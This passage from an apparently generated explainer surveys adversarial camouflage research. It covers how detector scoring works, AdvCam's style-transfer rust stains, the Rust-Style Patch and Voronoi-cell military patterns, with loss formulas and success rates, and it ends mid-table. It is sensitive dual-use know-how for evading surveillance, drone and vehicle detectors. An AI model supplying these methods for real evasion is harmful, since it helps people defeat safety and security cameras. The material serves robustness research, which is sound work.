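# Adversarial camouflage that imitates rust stains and military patterns

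## How a surface texture can hide an object from a detector

Adversarial camouflage is a surface pattern computed to make an object detector miss the object that carries it, while looking to people like something ordinary, such as rust on a steel panel or the print of a military uniform. An object detector is a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. Surveillance cameras, driver-assistance systems and drones use such models. The object stays visible to the camera, but the pattern changes the numbers that the detector computes from the image.

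Adversarial texture is a broader term for any surface pattern computed to make a vision model err. An adversarial patch is such a texture confined to one bounded area of the object or scene. Most researchers publish these attacks as tests of robustness, since a detector that scores well on ordinary test images may still fail on images designed to fool it.

### Boxes, scores and thresholds

A detector computes far more boxes than its user sees. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes the layout for YOLOv2, which produces all its boxes in a single pass over the image. The network reduces the picture to a grid 32 times coarser than the original and outputs five candidate boxes for each cell, which makes 845 candidates for an image 416 pixels square. Each candidate has a position and size, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box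 holds any object) and one score per class. Multiplying the objectness score by the class score gives the confidence. Other detectors also output boxes with classes and confidences, but they compute them differently. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, and recent YOLO versions have no objectness score.

Most candidate boxes are worthless, so the software discards those with confidence below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually sit on the same object. The standard measure of their overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two identical boxes have an IoU of 1, which falls to 1/3 if one box is moved sideways by half its width. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box and deletes less confident ones that overlap it too much.

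Suppose a detector processes an image of a person in a car park and displays only boxes with a confidence above 0.4 (all figures here are invented). When the person wears a plain jacket, the best box has an objectness score of 0.90 and a person score of 0.92, which multiply to a confidence of 0.83, so the box appears on the screen. An adversarial texture on the jacket lowers the two scores to 0.35 and 0.90. The confidence drops to about 0.32, and the software discards the box. The person is hidden only if every other candidate box on them also falls below 0.4, because otherwise one of those boxes would be displayed instead. At a threshold of 0.3, the same jacket would have failed to hide the person.

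Whether an object counts as hidden therefore depends on the detector's confidence threshold. Thys and colleagues used 0.4, which they chose from the detector's accuracy curve on unaltered images. Huang, Gao and colleagues lowered the threshold for Faster R-CNN from the default 0.8 to 0.5 in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019). This made the test harder for their own attack, because boxes with lower confidence then counted as detections.

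Researchers also disagree about which boxes count as detections. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, counted a person as having evaded the detector if it placed no confident box near them or gave the box there a class other than "person". Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, recorded a partial success when the box covered less than half of the person. Huang and colleagues ignored overlap and checked only whether the detector gave the right label.

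The overlap (IoU) required for a box to count as a detection can greatly change the result. When Yan and colleagues tested an older clothing texture, AdvTexture, against Faster R-CNN, it hid the person in 8.12% of cases with an IoU threshold of 0.01 and in 62.20% with a threshold of 0.5, probably because the texture displaced or shrank boxes without removing them. In most of the cases counted as hidden at the 0.5 threshold, a guard watching the screen would still have seen a box near the person.

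### The quantity that the optimisation lowers

Attacks of this kind come out of an optimisation with two wishes in it. The adversarial loss, $L_{adv}$, falls as the detector's confidence in the target falls. The naturalness loss, $L_{nat}$, falls as the texture comes closer to a chosen ordinary appearance. Write $x$ for the texture and $t$ for a random set of viewing conditions, drawn from a range $T$, under which the texture appears in a picture. The total loss is then

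$$L(x) = L_{nat}(x) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L_{adv}(t(x))\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over those random conditions and $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets the weight of the attack.

Thys and colleagues started with a patch of random pixel values, pasted it onto people in photographs, ran the detector and computed the loss. They used calculus to find the direction in which to change each pixel to lower the loss. The optimiser then changed the pixels slightly in that direction and repeated the cycle, keeping the detector's own parameters fixed.

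Thys and colleagues tried designing patches to lower the class score, the objectness score, or the product of the two. Lowering the class score tended to make the detector classify the person as something else. One patch came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Lowering the objectness score worked best. Yan and colleagues object to relying on confidence at all, because a detector may still place an accurate box on a person whose class score has dropped. Their loss instead penalises the overlap between confident person boxes and the person's true position.

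Raising $\lambda$, the weight on the adversarial loss, makes the attack stronger but the texture less natural. Suppose a plain rust texture has a naturalness loss of 0.1 and an adversarial loss of 0.8, and a garish one has 0.9 and 0.2. With $\lambda = 1$ the totals are 0.9 and 1.1, so minimizing the total loss favors the rust. With $\lambda = 2$ they are 1.7 and 1.3, which favors the garish texture. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture and draw no boxes. Raising $\lambda$ from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the success rate by up to 20%, whereas enlarging the attacked region increased it by up to 40%.

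Values of $\lambda$ cannot be compared directly between papers, because they depend on the scale of the losses and some researchers attach the weight to the other term. Yan and colleagues multiply the naturalness loss, so in their formula a higher weight means a more natural-looking texture. Minimising $L_{adv} + \mu L_{nat}$ gives the same texture as the formula above with $\lambda = 1/\mu$. Some methods have no naturalness loss and instead restrict the texture beforehand. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes a pattern of coloured cells in which the optimiser can move the cells but cannot add colours to the fixed palette.

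### Why the texture has to be visible

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the average over $t$ and named the technique expectation over transformation. Earlier attacks optimised one fixed image and often stopped working after a slight turn or a change of light. Athalye and colleagues drew new random conditions at every step (rotation, scale, brightness, camera noise) and lowered the average loss over them, so that the result did not depend on a single view. For solid objects, they included the rendering of the 3D model in the random transformation. Their best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle whose surface makes a classifier output "rifle". In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier gave "rifle" 82 times and "turtle" twice. Thys and colleagues used the same idea for their patch, with rotations of up to 20 degrees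 each way and random changes of size, noise, brightness and contrast.

Athalye and colleagues found that robustness to a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the image. This is one reason why perturbations in the early literature that changed each pixel too little for the eye to notice are of little use on real surfaces.

Printing and photography are the other reason. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) traces the loss to two steps that a purely digital attack skips, manufacturing the pattern and capturing it with a camera. Each step adds errors that can easily be as large as a faint perturbation. For example, if a pattern makes neighbouring pixels alternately 16 levels brighter and 16 levels darker, on a scale of 255, the changes cancel out when the object is twice as far away, because the camera merges each pair into one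 pixel. A dark stain several centimetres wide would still show up at that distance, but smaller.

Duan and colleagues report that a standard attack on image files could fool their classifier with changes of at most 16 levels per pixel. The same attack needed 128 levels, half the full range, to make a printed pattern pass for a street sign, and it failed even at that strength in a second test with a logo on a jersey. People will therefore see a texture that works in front of a camera, but what they will take it for remains open. Wang, Liu and colleagues accordingly describe naturalness in the physical world as "perceptible but not conspicuous".

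The optimisation described so far is a white-box attack, which requires access to the detector's internals to work out how to change each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access. They can optimise the texture against a different detector and rely on transfer, the effect of a texture on a model it was not optimised against. They can also send the target many images and estimate the direction of change from its outputs. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a software library, includes this technique for classifiers. White-box results are close to a best case for the attacker, so black-box results are usually the relevant ones when the camera belongs to someone else.

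### Two ways of keeping score

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images or video frames in which the attack achieves its aim, which here usually means that the detector misses the target. It is calculated at one threshold. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026), which tested camouflage clothing, reports ASR as 100% minus recall, where recall is the share of real people that the detector finds.

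Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's performance across all confidence thresholds. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve and ranges from 0 to 1. Many researchers also average AP over several IoU requirements, commonly from 0.5 to 0.95. A successful hiding attack lowers AP and raises ASR.

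Attack success rate (ASR) cannot be converted into average precision (AP), as an example with ten pictures of one person each shows. Without any texture, the detector finds all ten people at a confidence of 0.9 and draws no false boxes. Texture A lowers all ten confidences to 0.35. At a threshold of 0.4 its ASR is 100%, yet AP stays at 1.0 because it also takes into account lower thresholds, where the detector still finds all ten people and draws no false boxes. Texture B hides five people at every threshold and leaves the other five at 0.9, so its ASR is 50% and AP falls to 0.5. Texture A is therefore twice as effective as B when measured by ASR, but has no effect when measured by AP.

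False boxes widen the gap further because they count against AP but not ASR. In the AdvTiles tests, three textures had almost the same ASR, between 96.9% and 97.5%, but the detector's precision was 63.4% with one, 24.8% with another and 8.4% with the third.

Attack success rate (ASR) and average precision (AP) both need to be compared with a control, an unoptimised pattern of the same kind and colours, because such a pattern usually has some effect on the detector. In the AdvTiles tests, random camouflage already had an ASR of 12.8%. Thys and colleagues found that a patch of random noise cut recall from 100% to 87.14%, while their best optimised patch cut it to 26.46%. The AP of the control can also change with the background. In the Voronoi study, one palette lowered AP from 0.70 for the reference patterns to 0.26 on the original backgrounds, and from 0.89 to 0.38 when the researchers pasted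 the same figures onto new backgrounds. The final AP was higher on the new backgrounds, but the texture had reduced it by more (0.51, compared with 0.44 on the originals).

### From printed patches to ordinary-looking surfaces

The first physical attacks on detectors concentrated on stop signs, which all look alike. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes a patch by Liu and colleagues that did not need to be on an object and could make the detector miss everything in an image from any position in it. People are harder to hide because their clothes, build and posture vary. In 2019, Thys and colleagues hid people from a detector with a printed square about 40 cm wide, held in front of the body. It worked best at the centre of the person, where the optimisation had placed it, but its garish colours made it obvious to passers-by.

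An odd pattern can draw the attention of guards or soldiers, though this hardly matters if nobody is watching the camera. Huang and colleagues objected to noisy, meaningless, mosaic-like textures and constrained their own patterns to resemble natural images. When volunteers wearing these patterns were filmed walking towards the camera, Faster R-CNN still recognised a person in only 15% to 34% of the frames, depending on the scene. In the team's simulated scenes, ordinary army camouflage clothing left the detection rate at 0.93 or above, so a military look alone does not confuse a detector, and the pattern has to be optimised to do so.

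Researchers have since become more specific about which ordinary appearance to imitate, and one option is wear. With their AdvCam method, Duan and colleagues disguised an attack on a stop sign as stains, and rust on a vehicle or container works the same way. An observer attributes such marks to age and weather, so the naturalness loss compares the texture with a picture of real wear.

The texture on a uniform, by contrast, should look deliberate, because nobody expects a uniform to look accidental. It should have the colours and shapes of an established military pattern, so that an observer can look straight at it without harming the attack. The Voronoi patterns are an example, since their cells resemble splinter camouflage, a style built from angular patches of colour.

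Blending into the background is a more demanding aim, because the observer should not notice the object at all. The texture has to match the scene, which changes whenever the object moves. Yan and colleagues estimate the light and the dominant colours of the surroundings and shift the texture towards them. Military patterns are designed to blend in, so the last two aims often overlap, but evidence that a texture achieves one doesn't show that it achieves the other. A jacket can pass for standard woodland issue and still stand out in a car park. The Voronoi study uses woodland and desert palettes but explicitly makes no claim of physical stealth.

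## Rust-stain patches made by style transfer

Style transfer repaints an image with the colours and textures of a reference image, for example to make a holiday photograph look like an oil painting. It compares the two images using statistics of neural-network features. These statistics do not depend on the exact position of each mark, so style transfer can produce a new rust stain that resembles a photographed one without copying it. An attacker can therefore arrange the stain to cause a vision model to make errors.

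Duan and colleagues built AdvCam on this idea in 2020. In 2023, Deng, Zhang and colleagues used it against an object detector in *Rust-Style Patch*, with rust as the style. Recent papers still cite both methods as the standard examples of an attack that looks like something ordinary.

### What AdvCam optimises

AdvCam starts with a photograph of the target. A person marks the region that may change with a mask and chooses a reference image showing the desired style. For a stop sign, Duan and colleagues used stains, snow and discoloration. After each optimisation step, the software restores every pixel outside the mask to its original value.

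Write $x_0$ for the original photograph, $x'$ for the altered one and $x_s$ for the reference image. The total loss is

$$L = L_s + L_c + L_m + \lambda L_{adv}$$

Here $L_s$ is the style loss, $L_c$ the content loss, $L_m$ the smoothness loss, $L_{adv}$ the adversarial loss and $\lambda$ its weight. The first three terms make up the naturalness loss.

The style loss does most of the work of making the region look stained. To compute it, AdvCam passes both images through a convolutional network, which consists of layers of small filters. Each filter slides over the image and outputs a high number wherever it meets the pattern it responds to, such as a boundary between dark and light. The outputs of one filter form a map, or channel. If $F_{ik}$ is the value of channel $i$ at position $k$, the Gram matrix of the layer has the entries

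$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

Each entry measures how strongly two channels respond in the same places. The entries on the diagonal measure how strongly each channel responds overall.

A toy layer with two channels and four positions shows the effect. Suppose that one channel responds to reddish brown and the other to rough edges (real channels rarely have such tidy meanings). In the photograph of rust, both channels have the values (1, 0, 1, 0), because the brown areas are also the rough ones. Every entry of the Gram matrix is then 1 + 1 = 2:

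$$G_{rust} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now shift the stain by one position, so that both channels read (0, 1, 0, 1). The Gram matrix stays the same and the style loss is zero. In a third picture, the brown channel reads (1, 0, 1, 0) and the rough channel (0, 1, 0, 1). This picture contains as much brown and as much roughness as the rust, but the brown parts are smooth, like fresh paint:

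$$G_{paint} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Two entries differ from the rust matrix by 2, so the squared differences add up to 8. Comparing the pictures position by position would reverse the ranking, because the shifted stain differs from the original in all eight values, a squared difference of 8, while the brown paint differs in only four.

AdvCam adds up the squared differences over a set of layers:

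$$L_s = \sum_{l} \big\lVert G(F_l(x_s)) - G(F_l(x')) \big\rVert_2^2$$

Early layers respond to colour and fine edges and later ones to larger structures, so the sum over layers captures both the grain of a stain and its blotches. These features can come from any public network, so an attacker can compute, without access to the target model, the part of the loss that makes the texture look natural.

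Because the style loss discards information about position, it stays low even when a convincing patch of rust begins in the middle of a smooth, dry panel, where no real rust would start. The formula doesn't correct this, so the person who draws the mask has to.

### Keeping the sign legible and changing its label

Repainting a whole stop sign in the style of rust could destroy its lettering, and people would notice that at once. The content loss prevents this by comparing the altered picture with the original, position by position, in the deeper layers of the network:

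$$L_c = \sum_{l} \big\lVert F_l(x_0) - F_l(x') \big\rVert_2^2$$

Duan and colleagues treat this term as optional because a small region of bare paint has no content to preserve, so the stain can cover it freely. In their comparison, the term visibly helped on a traffic sign but made little difference on a table lamp.

The smoothness loss adds up the differences between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right:

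$$L_m = \sum_{p} \sqrt{d_{\text{below}}(p)^2 + d_{\text{right}}(p)^2}$$

Here $d_{\text{below}}(p)$ and $d_{\text{right}}(p)$ are the differences in value between pixel $p$ and those two neighbours. The formula penalizes scattered dots more than solid blotches. One hundred isolated pixels, each 10 levels brighter than a plain background, add about 3,414 to the sum. Arranged in a square, the same pixels add only about 394, because neighbouring values differ only at the square's border. The term improved appearance only slightly in the digital examples, but Duan and colleagues still recommend it for printed textures because earlier work on adversarial spectacles found that smooth patterns survive photography better.

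The adversarial loss depends on the attacker's aim. If any wrong label will do, it is the logarithm of the probability $p_y$ that the classifier gives to the true class $y$. If the attacker wants a particular wrong class $t$, the loss also rewards a high probability for that class:

$$L_{adv} = \log p_y(x') \qquad \text{or} \qquad L_{adv} = -\log p_t(x') + \log p_y(x')$$

If the probability of "street sign" falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the first version of the loss drops from about −0.11 to −2.30. A further fall to 0.01 lowers it by another 2.30, although the label was almost certainly wrong already. Because the loss has no lower bound, the optimiser can keep worsening the stain's appearance after the attack has succeeded. AdvCam limits this by starting with $\lambda$ at 1,000 and raising it in steps of 1,000 only until the attack works.

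A more direct remedy is to stop penalising scores that are already low enough. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, do this for flat decals on vehicle roofs seen from almost straight above. Their loss includes a pixel's "vehicle" score only while it exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, lowering the score further doesn't reduce the loss, so the appearance terms determine the texture. Unlike AdvCam, their method compares each point of the decal with the same point of a reference design and penalises only colour differences beyond a fixed limit. This ties the marks to their positions in the design, which the Gram matrix does not do.

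For printed attacks, AdvCam randomly varies rotation, size and colour during the optimisation and places the result on random backgrounds. This serves the same purpose as expectation over transformation, but the formula in the paper takes the maximum adversarial loss over these conditions, whereas Athalye and colleagues took the average. The choice can change which texture the optimisation favours. Suppose that one stain has losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 under three lighting conditions and another has 0.6 under all three. Averaging favours the first stain (0.5 against 0.6), but taking the maximum favours the second (0.6 against 1.0) because it does not fail badly under any condition.

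### What the AdvCam tests showed

AdvCam attacked image classifiers, and Duan and colleagues left object detection to future work. They trained two copies of VGG-19, a convolutional classifier, separately on ImageNet, a large image collection. They then optimised each texture on one copy and tested it on the other. This is harder than a white-box attack because the copies have different weights, but much easier than attacking a stranger's system because they share the same architecture and training images.

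In a digital test with 150 photographs from five classes, Duan and colleagues tried to make a network mistake each class for a particular wrong one, such as a mailbox for an entertainment centre. AdvCam succeeded on 122 photographs, or 81%. A standard attack that changes every pixel of the object by at most 16 levels succeeded on 132. A patch with no limit on pixel changes succeeded on 101, but it had to fit into a circle inside the object, so its lower count is not evidence that disguise makes an attack stronger. The results do suggest that an attack can have a natural style and still succeed often, at least against a closely related network. The style image in this test was another photograph from the same class, so the results provide little evidence about stains in particular.

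In each physical test, the researchers photographed the target object with a smartphone, computed the altered image, printed it on A3 or A4 paper and placed the print on the object or in its place. They then took 20 photographs with the same phone from various angles and distances. One print gave tree bark a texture that the classifier labelled "street sign". Another put a cartoon logo on a jersey, which the classifier labelled "Irish terrier".

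The traffic-sign test comes closest to imitating rust. Duan and colleagues produced three versions of a sign with different styles of stain, and the classifier labelled them "barbershop" with high confidence. The stains are smooth and irregular and resemble years of weather and dirt. These successful examples show that a printed stain can mislead a classifier in front of a camera, but the paper doesn't give the share of photographs in which the attack worked. Even 20 successes in 20 photographs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, by the usual 95% confidence limit.

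Making a classifier output the wrong label is also a weaker result than hiding an object from a detector. If a classifier gives "barbershop" a probability of 0.50 and "street sign" 0.45, it outputs the wrong label and the attack counts as a success. A detector with a threshold of 0.4 could still draw a box labeled as a sign if it gave the sign the same score of 0.45.

### The Rust-Style Patch

Deng and colleagues took on the harder task of hiding an object. They attacked YOLOv3, the successor to YOLOv2, and used only rust as the style.

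The method uses an attention technique to select the parts of the object that matter most for detection, within a preset limit that keeps the area small. This replaces one of the manual choices in AdvCam. Style transfer then fills the selected area with a rust-like texture. The optimisation combines a naturalness loss, which keeps the texture looking like rust, with an adversarial detection loss. A further step adapts the patch to real-world physical conditions.

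The detection loss is the main departure from AdvCam, because the probabilities of a whole-image classifier have no exact counterpart in a detector. *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) compares several replacements that researchers have tried against aerial detectors. One lowers the objectness of the boxes that survive non-maximum suppression, another averages the confidence over the detected objects, and a third combines confidence and objectness in one loss. The average can be low even when the attack fails. If three boxes on a vehicle have confidences of 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05, the average is only 0.35, but the detector still displays the first box.

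The rust patch achieved an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.7% in image files. This result probably refers to pictures of stop signs, because Deng and colleagues list it under "Disappearance Attack", the name of an earlier attack on stop signs. According to the survey *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023), the earlier attack hid a stop sign from a detector with an adversarial poster over the whole sign or stickers on parts of it.

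The second digital figure is an ASR of 78.2% on NWPU VHR-10, a public set of overhead photographs with ten classes of object. Rust would look plausible on some of these, such as ships, storage tanks, bridges and vehicles, but not on tennis courts or baseball diamonds. An average over all of them measures how well the optimisation works, but it may not apply to the objects that an attacker could plausibly cover with rust.

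An attack by Lu and colleagues, whose patch had no rust-like disguise, lowered average precision (AP) on the same set of aerial pictures from 88.1% to 64.2%, according to the review by Shrestha and colleagues. The two attacks cannot be ranked because their results use different measures, but together they show that more than one kind of patch attack works on these pictures.

### Printed rust, indoors and outdoors

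Deng and colleagues report that the rust patch's attack success rate fell from 95.7% in digital tests to 70.6% indoors and 65.3% outdoors when the patch was printed. They compare these results with two earlier attacks on object detectors, a physical attack that Song and colleagues published in 2018 and NaturalAE, which Xue and colleagues published in 2021.

| Attack | ASR indoors | ASR outdoors |
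|---|---|---|
| Rust patch (Deng and colleagues) | 70.6% | 65.3% |
| Song and colleagues | 72.7% | 56.7% |
| NaturalAE | 62.0% | 72.0% |

The rust patch comes second in both columns. The 2018 attack by Song and colleagues was stronger indoors by about two percentage points, and NaturalAE was clearly stronger outdoors. The rust patch has a simple average of 68.0% across the two settings, compared with 67.0% for NaturalAE and 64.7% for the attack by Song and colleagues. These differences are too small to show that rust is the strongest of the three, but they suggest that the disguise weakened the patch only a little, which an attacker who cares about appearance would accept.

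Deng and colleagues also combine several qualities into a single score, which is 25.0 for rust and 8.7 and 2.5 for the other two methods. The three scores are proportional to the average success rate multiplied by the similarity to the clean image and divided by the patch size, so halving the patch size would double the score. Rust's lead over NaturalAE, which altered the whole target, therefore comes mostly from the rust patch being small.

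The table of printed results uses the clean object as its baseline, with an attack success rate of 0%. An unoptimised rust stain of the same size would have been a more informative control. Shrestha and colleagues, who studied roof decals, attribute most of the raw success against detectors to the mere presence of something on the roof. Neither of their two main patches beat a control decal of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points on any of the four detectors.

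However, covering alone can hardly explain the printed rust results. When Deng and colleagues left out the adaptation to physical conditions, the attack success rate fell from 70.6% to 22.0%. If the two patches were about the same size, the rust-coloured covering alone accounts for at most 22 percentage points of the success rate, and the optimisation accounts for the rest.

The results from the printed tests are not evidence that the attack works from above, although the paper's title refers to remote sensing. Deng and colleagues link their physical experiments to COCO, a collection of everyday photographs mostly taken at ground level. Their evidence for aerial images is a separate result on NWPU VHR-10, which comes from image files. The printed target was probably a stop sign, since one of the two comparison attacks was designed for stop signs and COCO has a "stop sign" class.

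The review by Shrestha and colleagues lists the Rust-Style Patch among attacks tested on real aerial images. This group includes attacks in which the patch was added to a real photograph digitally, and several of its entries were tested only digitally. The listing therefore does not show that the Rust-Style Patch was printed and tested physically.

The printed decals in the other study by Shrestha and colleagues are closer to the missing experiment, though they did not imitate rust. The researchers did not detect the attack carrying over from simulation to print in photographs taken from above. They put an upper limit of 13.3% on its success rate in those photographs, which is still compatible with the 12.1% they had found in simulation. The stop-sign results are thus a poor guide to printed rust on a vehicle seen from a drone, because the camera is further away, the object takes up fewer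 pixels and the detector has learned a different view of it.

### Why rust, and what it rules out

Rust suits this kind of attack because its appearance varies so much. Real stains have ragged outlines and fade into the surrounding paint, so a patch doesn't need the straight edge that makes a sticker noticeable. Rust stains also combine specks, streaks and broad blotches, so an optimiser can add marks of many sizes that each resemble marks on some real rusty surface. Rust contrasts strongly with white or yellow paint, which is useful because a printed texture must still work when captured by a camera.

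Observers have no exact picture to compare a rust patch with, because they don't know where the rust on a particular container should be. They do know what a stop sign looks like, so they would notice a missing letter. Shrestha and colleagues make a similar point when they say the rust patch "reads as surface weathering". They treat this as a perceptual criterion, separate from whether a given printer can reproduce the colours.

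Colour is the most obvious restriction. Iron rust ranges from orange through brown to nearly black, so a patch with areas of green or violet would not pass as rust. The style loss discourages such colours without forbidding them, so they can still appear if the adversarial loss has a high weight. The effect of restricting colour depends on the detector. Shrestha and colleagues compared sets of printable colours that differed in hue but matched in number, lightness and strength of colour, and found that the net success of the attack ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%. They did not test a rust palette, but the spread suggests that a narrow band of hues could help or hurt an attack considerably, and that nobody can predict which.

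The second restriction is where the patch can go. Rust is believable on steel, especially near seams, bolts and scratches where water collects, but not on glass, rubber or a plastic bumper. It can also look wrong on road signs, because many modern signs are made of aluminium, which does not rust, and only their steel fittings leave brown streaks. The Rust-Style Patch uses an attention technique to find the parts of an object that influence the detector, and these may not be parts that rust. If the most effective spot on a car is the windscreen, the attacker has to either put the patch there, where rust is not believable, or accept a weaker attack elsewhere.

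Repetition can also spoil the disguise. Many researchers optimise one texture for all objects of a class, since this saves computation. One rusty lorry attracts no attention, but ten in a car park with the same stain in the same place would look strange to anyone who compared them. An attacker could compute a separate stain for each vehicle, but would have to run a new optimisation each time.

Distance removes much of the detail that makes rust convincing. In the set-up Shrestha and colleagues used for their decals, each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a panel two metres wide was about 36 pixels across. At that scale, specks and thin orange fringes disappear, leaving only a few brown blotches wider than a hand. The low resolution makes the disguise easier to maintain, because a person looking at the same drone footage sees no more detail than the detector, but it also leaves the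 attack with less texture to use.

### Later work on style and wear

Cai, Di and colleagues (2024) later used the style loss for a texture other than rust. In *Stealthy Vehicle Adversarial Camouflage Texture Generation Based on Neural Style Transfer*, they added it to a method that covers an entire vehicle with an adversarial texture to attack object detectors. Like AdvCam, they compute the loss between the texture and a chosen style image, and they test the result both in image files and in the physical world. Unlike rust, their texture has to make the vehicle inconspicuous in a particular scene.

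*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) also attacks vehicle detectors and lists AdvCam among the most closely related methods. It criticises such methods for lacking explicit constraints to preserve the object's structure or fit the camouflage to the scene. The point about structure is only partly fair to AdvCam, whose content loss exists to keep the original object recognisable. But AdvCam does leave the fit with the scene to whoever picks the reference image, so that criticism is accurate.

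In their review, Shrestha and colleagues distinguish style transfer from two other ways of making a patch look natural. Some attackers search for a patch only among the pictures that a generative model trained on ordinary pictures can produce. Others penalise the distance between the patch and one chosen reference picture. For imitating wear, the second approach is more rigid, since it tends to reproduce one stain with small changes. A generative model could in principle produce endless varieties of rust, provided that its training pictures contained enough of them.

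Wear remains a minor theme in this literature. The review covers 107 papers published up to July 2026 and names twelve representative attacks that use printed patches against aerial detectors. The Rust-Style Patch is the only one of the twelve whose name refers to wear. Most of the others aim to make a patch work at different heights and on different detectors.

The 2023 results are also a limited guide to current systems because the detector is old. An attacker who relies on lowering YOLOv3's objectness score has to rewrite the loss for YOLOv8 and later versions, which lack that score. The Gram matrix can stay the same because it depends only on the picture and the network that supplies the features. A rust patch for a current detector could therefore keep the naturalness loss from 2020, but it would need a new detection loss and new tests.

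## Military patterns built from fixed colours and shapes

When a rust patch is made by style transfer, the optimiser can give any pixel any colour, and the naturalness loss only penalises unsuitable colours. Military camouflage can be constrained more strictly because it usually consists of a few flat colours in simple shapes. An attacker can fix the palette and the kind of shape in advance, so that the optimiser changes only the layout.

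When the colours are fixed, every pattern the optimiser can produce has the right colours, however heavily the loss is weighted towards the attack, but there are far fewer patterns to choose from. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, adjusts only 512 numbers, the horizontal and vertical positions of 256 points. Its patterns are 256 pixels square, so an attack on every pixel would have 196,608 colour values to adjust.

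In *Camouflaged Adversarial Patch Attack on Object Detector*, Kim, Yang and Oh (2023) included measures from military camouflage assessment when optimising their patches. They tested the patches against YOLOv5 on pictures of army tanks and report more realistic patterns with competitive attack performance. The Fraunhofer researchers say the method closest to theirs produces camouflage with a pretrained image generator, StyleGAN3, and optimises only the generator's input. The Fraunhofer method needs only a formula and a palette, not the training pictures that such a generator requires.

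### Cells around 256 seeds

A Voronoi diagram divides a surface into cells around a set of points, called seeds. Each cell contains every place nearer to its seed than to any other. The cells have straight edges, and neighbouring cells of the same colour merge into the larger angular shapes of splinter camouflage. The Fraunhofer researchers randomly chose five of the 13 palettes in Camogen, a camouflage generator, and gave each seed one colour from the palette.

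If every pixel simply took the colour of its nearest seed, the optimiser would have nothing to work with. A small movement of a seed would leave most pixels unchanged and make a few at the border jump to another colour, so there would be no gradual change to follow. The method therefore mixes the colours of all seeds, with weights that fall steeply with distance. Write $d_i(p)$ for the distance from pixel $p$ to seed $i$, $c_i$ for the colour of that seed and $n$ for the number of seeds. The weights $w_i$ and the colour $f$ of the pixel are

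$$w_i(p) = \frac{e^{-d_i(p)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{-d_k(p)/\tau}}, \qquad f(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(p)\, c_i$$

The weighting is a softmin, a smooth version of choosing the smallest distance. The temperature $\tau$, which the researchers set to 0.001, controls how smooth it is. The seeds start at random positions in a square with sides of length 1, so distances are fractions of the pattern's width and one pixel is about 0.004 wide.

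If a pixel is 0.050 away from a green seed and 0.052 from a brown one, with all others much further away, the difference is 0.002, or twice the temperature. The brown seed's weight is then $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, times that of the green one, which makes the pixel 88% green and 12% brown. If the brown seed is 0.060 away instead, the difference is 0.01, the ratio is $e^{-10}$, and the pixel is 99.995% green. The remaining brown is too weak to change any colour value by even one level out of 255.

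Only the borders of the cells therefore blur, except where two seeds almost coincide. On the straight line between two seeds, the difference in distance to them reaches 0.002 a quarter of a pixel from the border and 0.01 just over one pixel from it, while an average cell is about 16 pixels across. This difference can never exceed the gap between the seeds, so if a green and a brown seed are only 0.002 apart, their colours blend over the whole area they share. This explains why a few cells in the published patterns have soft edges.

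The same formula gives the gradient that moves the seeds. If seed $j$ moves away from a pixel, the colour of the pixel changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial f(p)}{\partial d_j(p)} = \frac{w_j(p)}{\tau}\,\big(f(p) - c_j\big)$$

The colour shifts away from $c_j$, but the shift is noticeable only where seed $j$ shares the pixel with a seed of another colour. In the example, the rate for the green seed at the mixed pixel is 105 times the difference between brown and green, but at the nearly pure pixel it is only 0.045 times that difference.

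The second gradient comes from the detector and shows, for each pixel, whether more brown or more green would lower the score for "person". The software combines the two gradients, adds up the results over all pixels and moves each seed a little. If more brown along a border would lower the score, the brown seed moves towards the border and the green seed moves away from it, which shifts the border into the green cell. Pixels in the middle of a cell have almost no effect on how the seeds move.

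The Voronoi method does not need the two extra loss terms that an ordinary adversarial patch needs, one to penalise invalid colours and one to encourage smoothness. The researchers optimised the patterns against YOLOv10b, a fast detector, by lowering its highest class scores.

### Pasted patches and full clothing

The Fraunhofer researchers first treated the pattern as an ordinary patch. They optimised it on InriaPerson, a set of photographs of people, with random changes of size, angle, colour and perspective. They then pasted it onto people in COCO photographs.

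For the clothing test, the researchers used 3DPeople, a set of computer-rendered figures with masks that mark the clothes. The masks let the pattern replace all the clothing while leaving the face, hands and outline unchanged. The researchers optimised new patterns on some of these images and tested them on others. Finally, they cut out the figures and placed them on pictures from BG-20k, a collection of backgrounds, slightly blurring the cut edges.

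The table gives the AP with unoptimised patterns, followed by the AP with optimised ones.

| Palette | Pasted on people in COCO | Clothing, original backgrounds | Clothing, new backgrounds |
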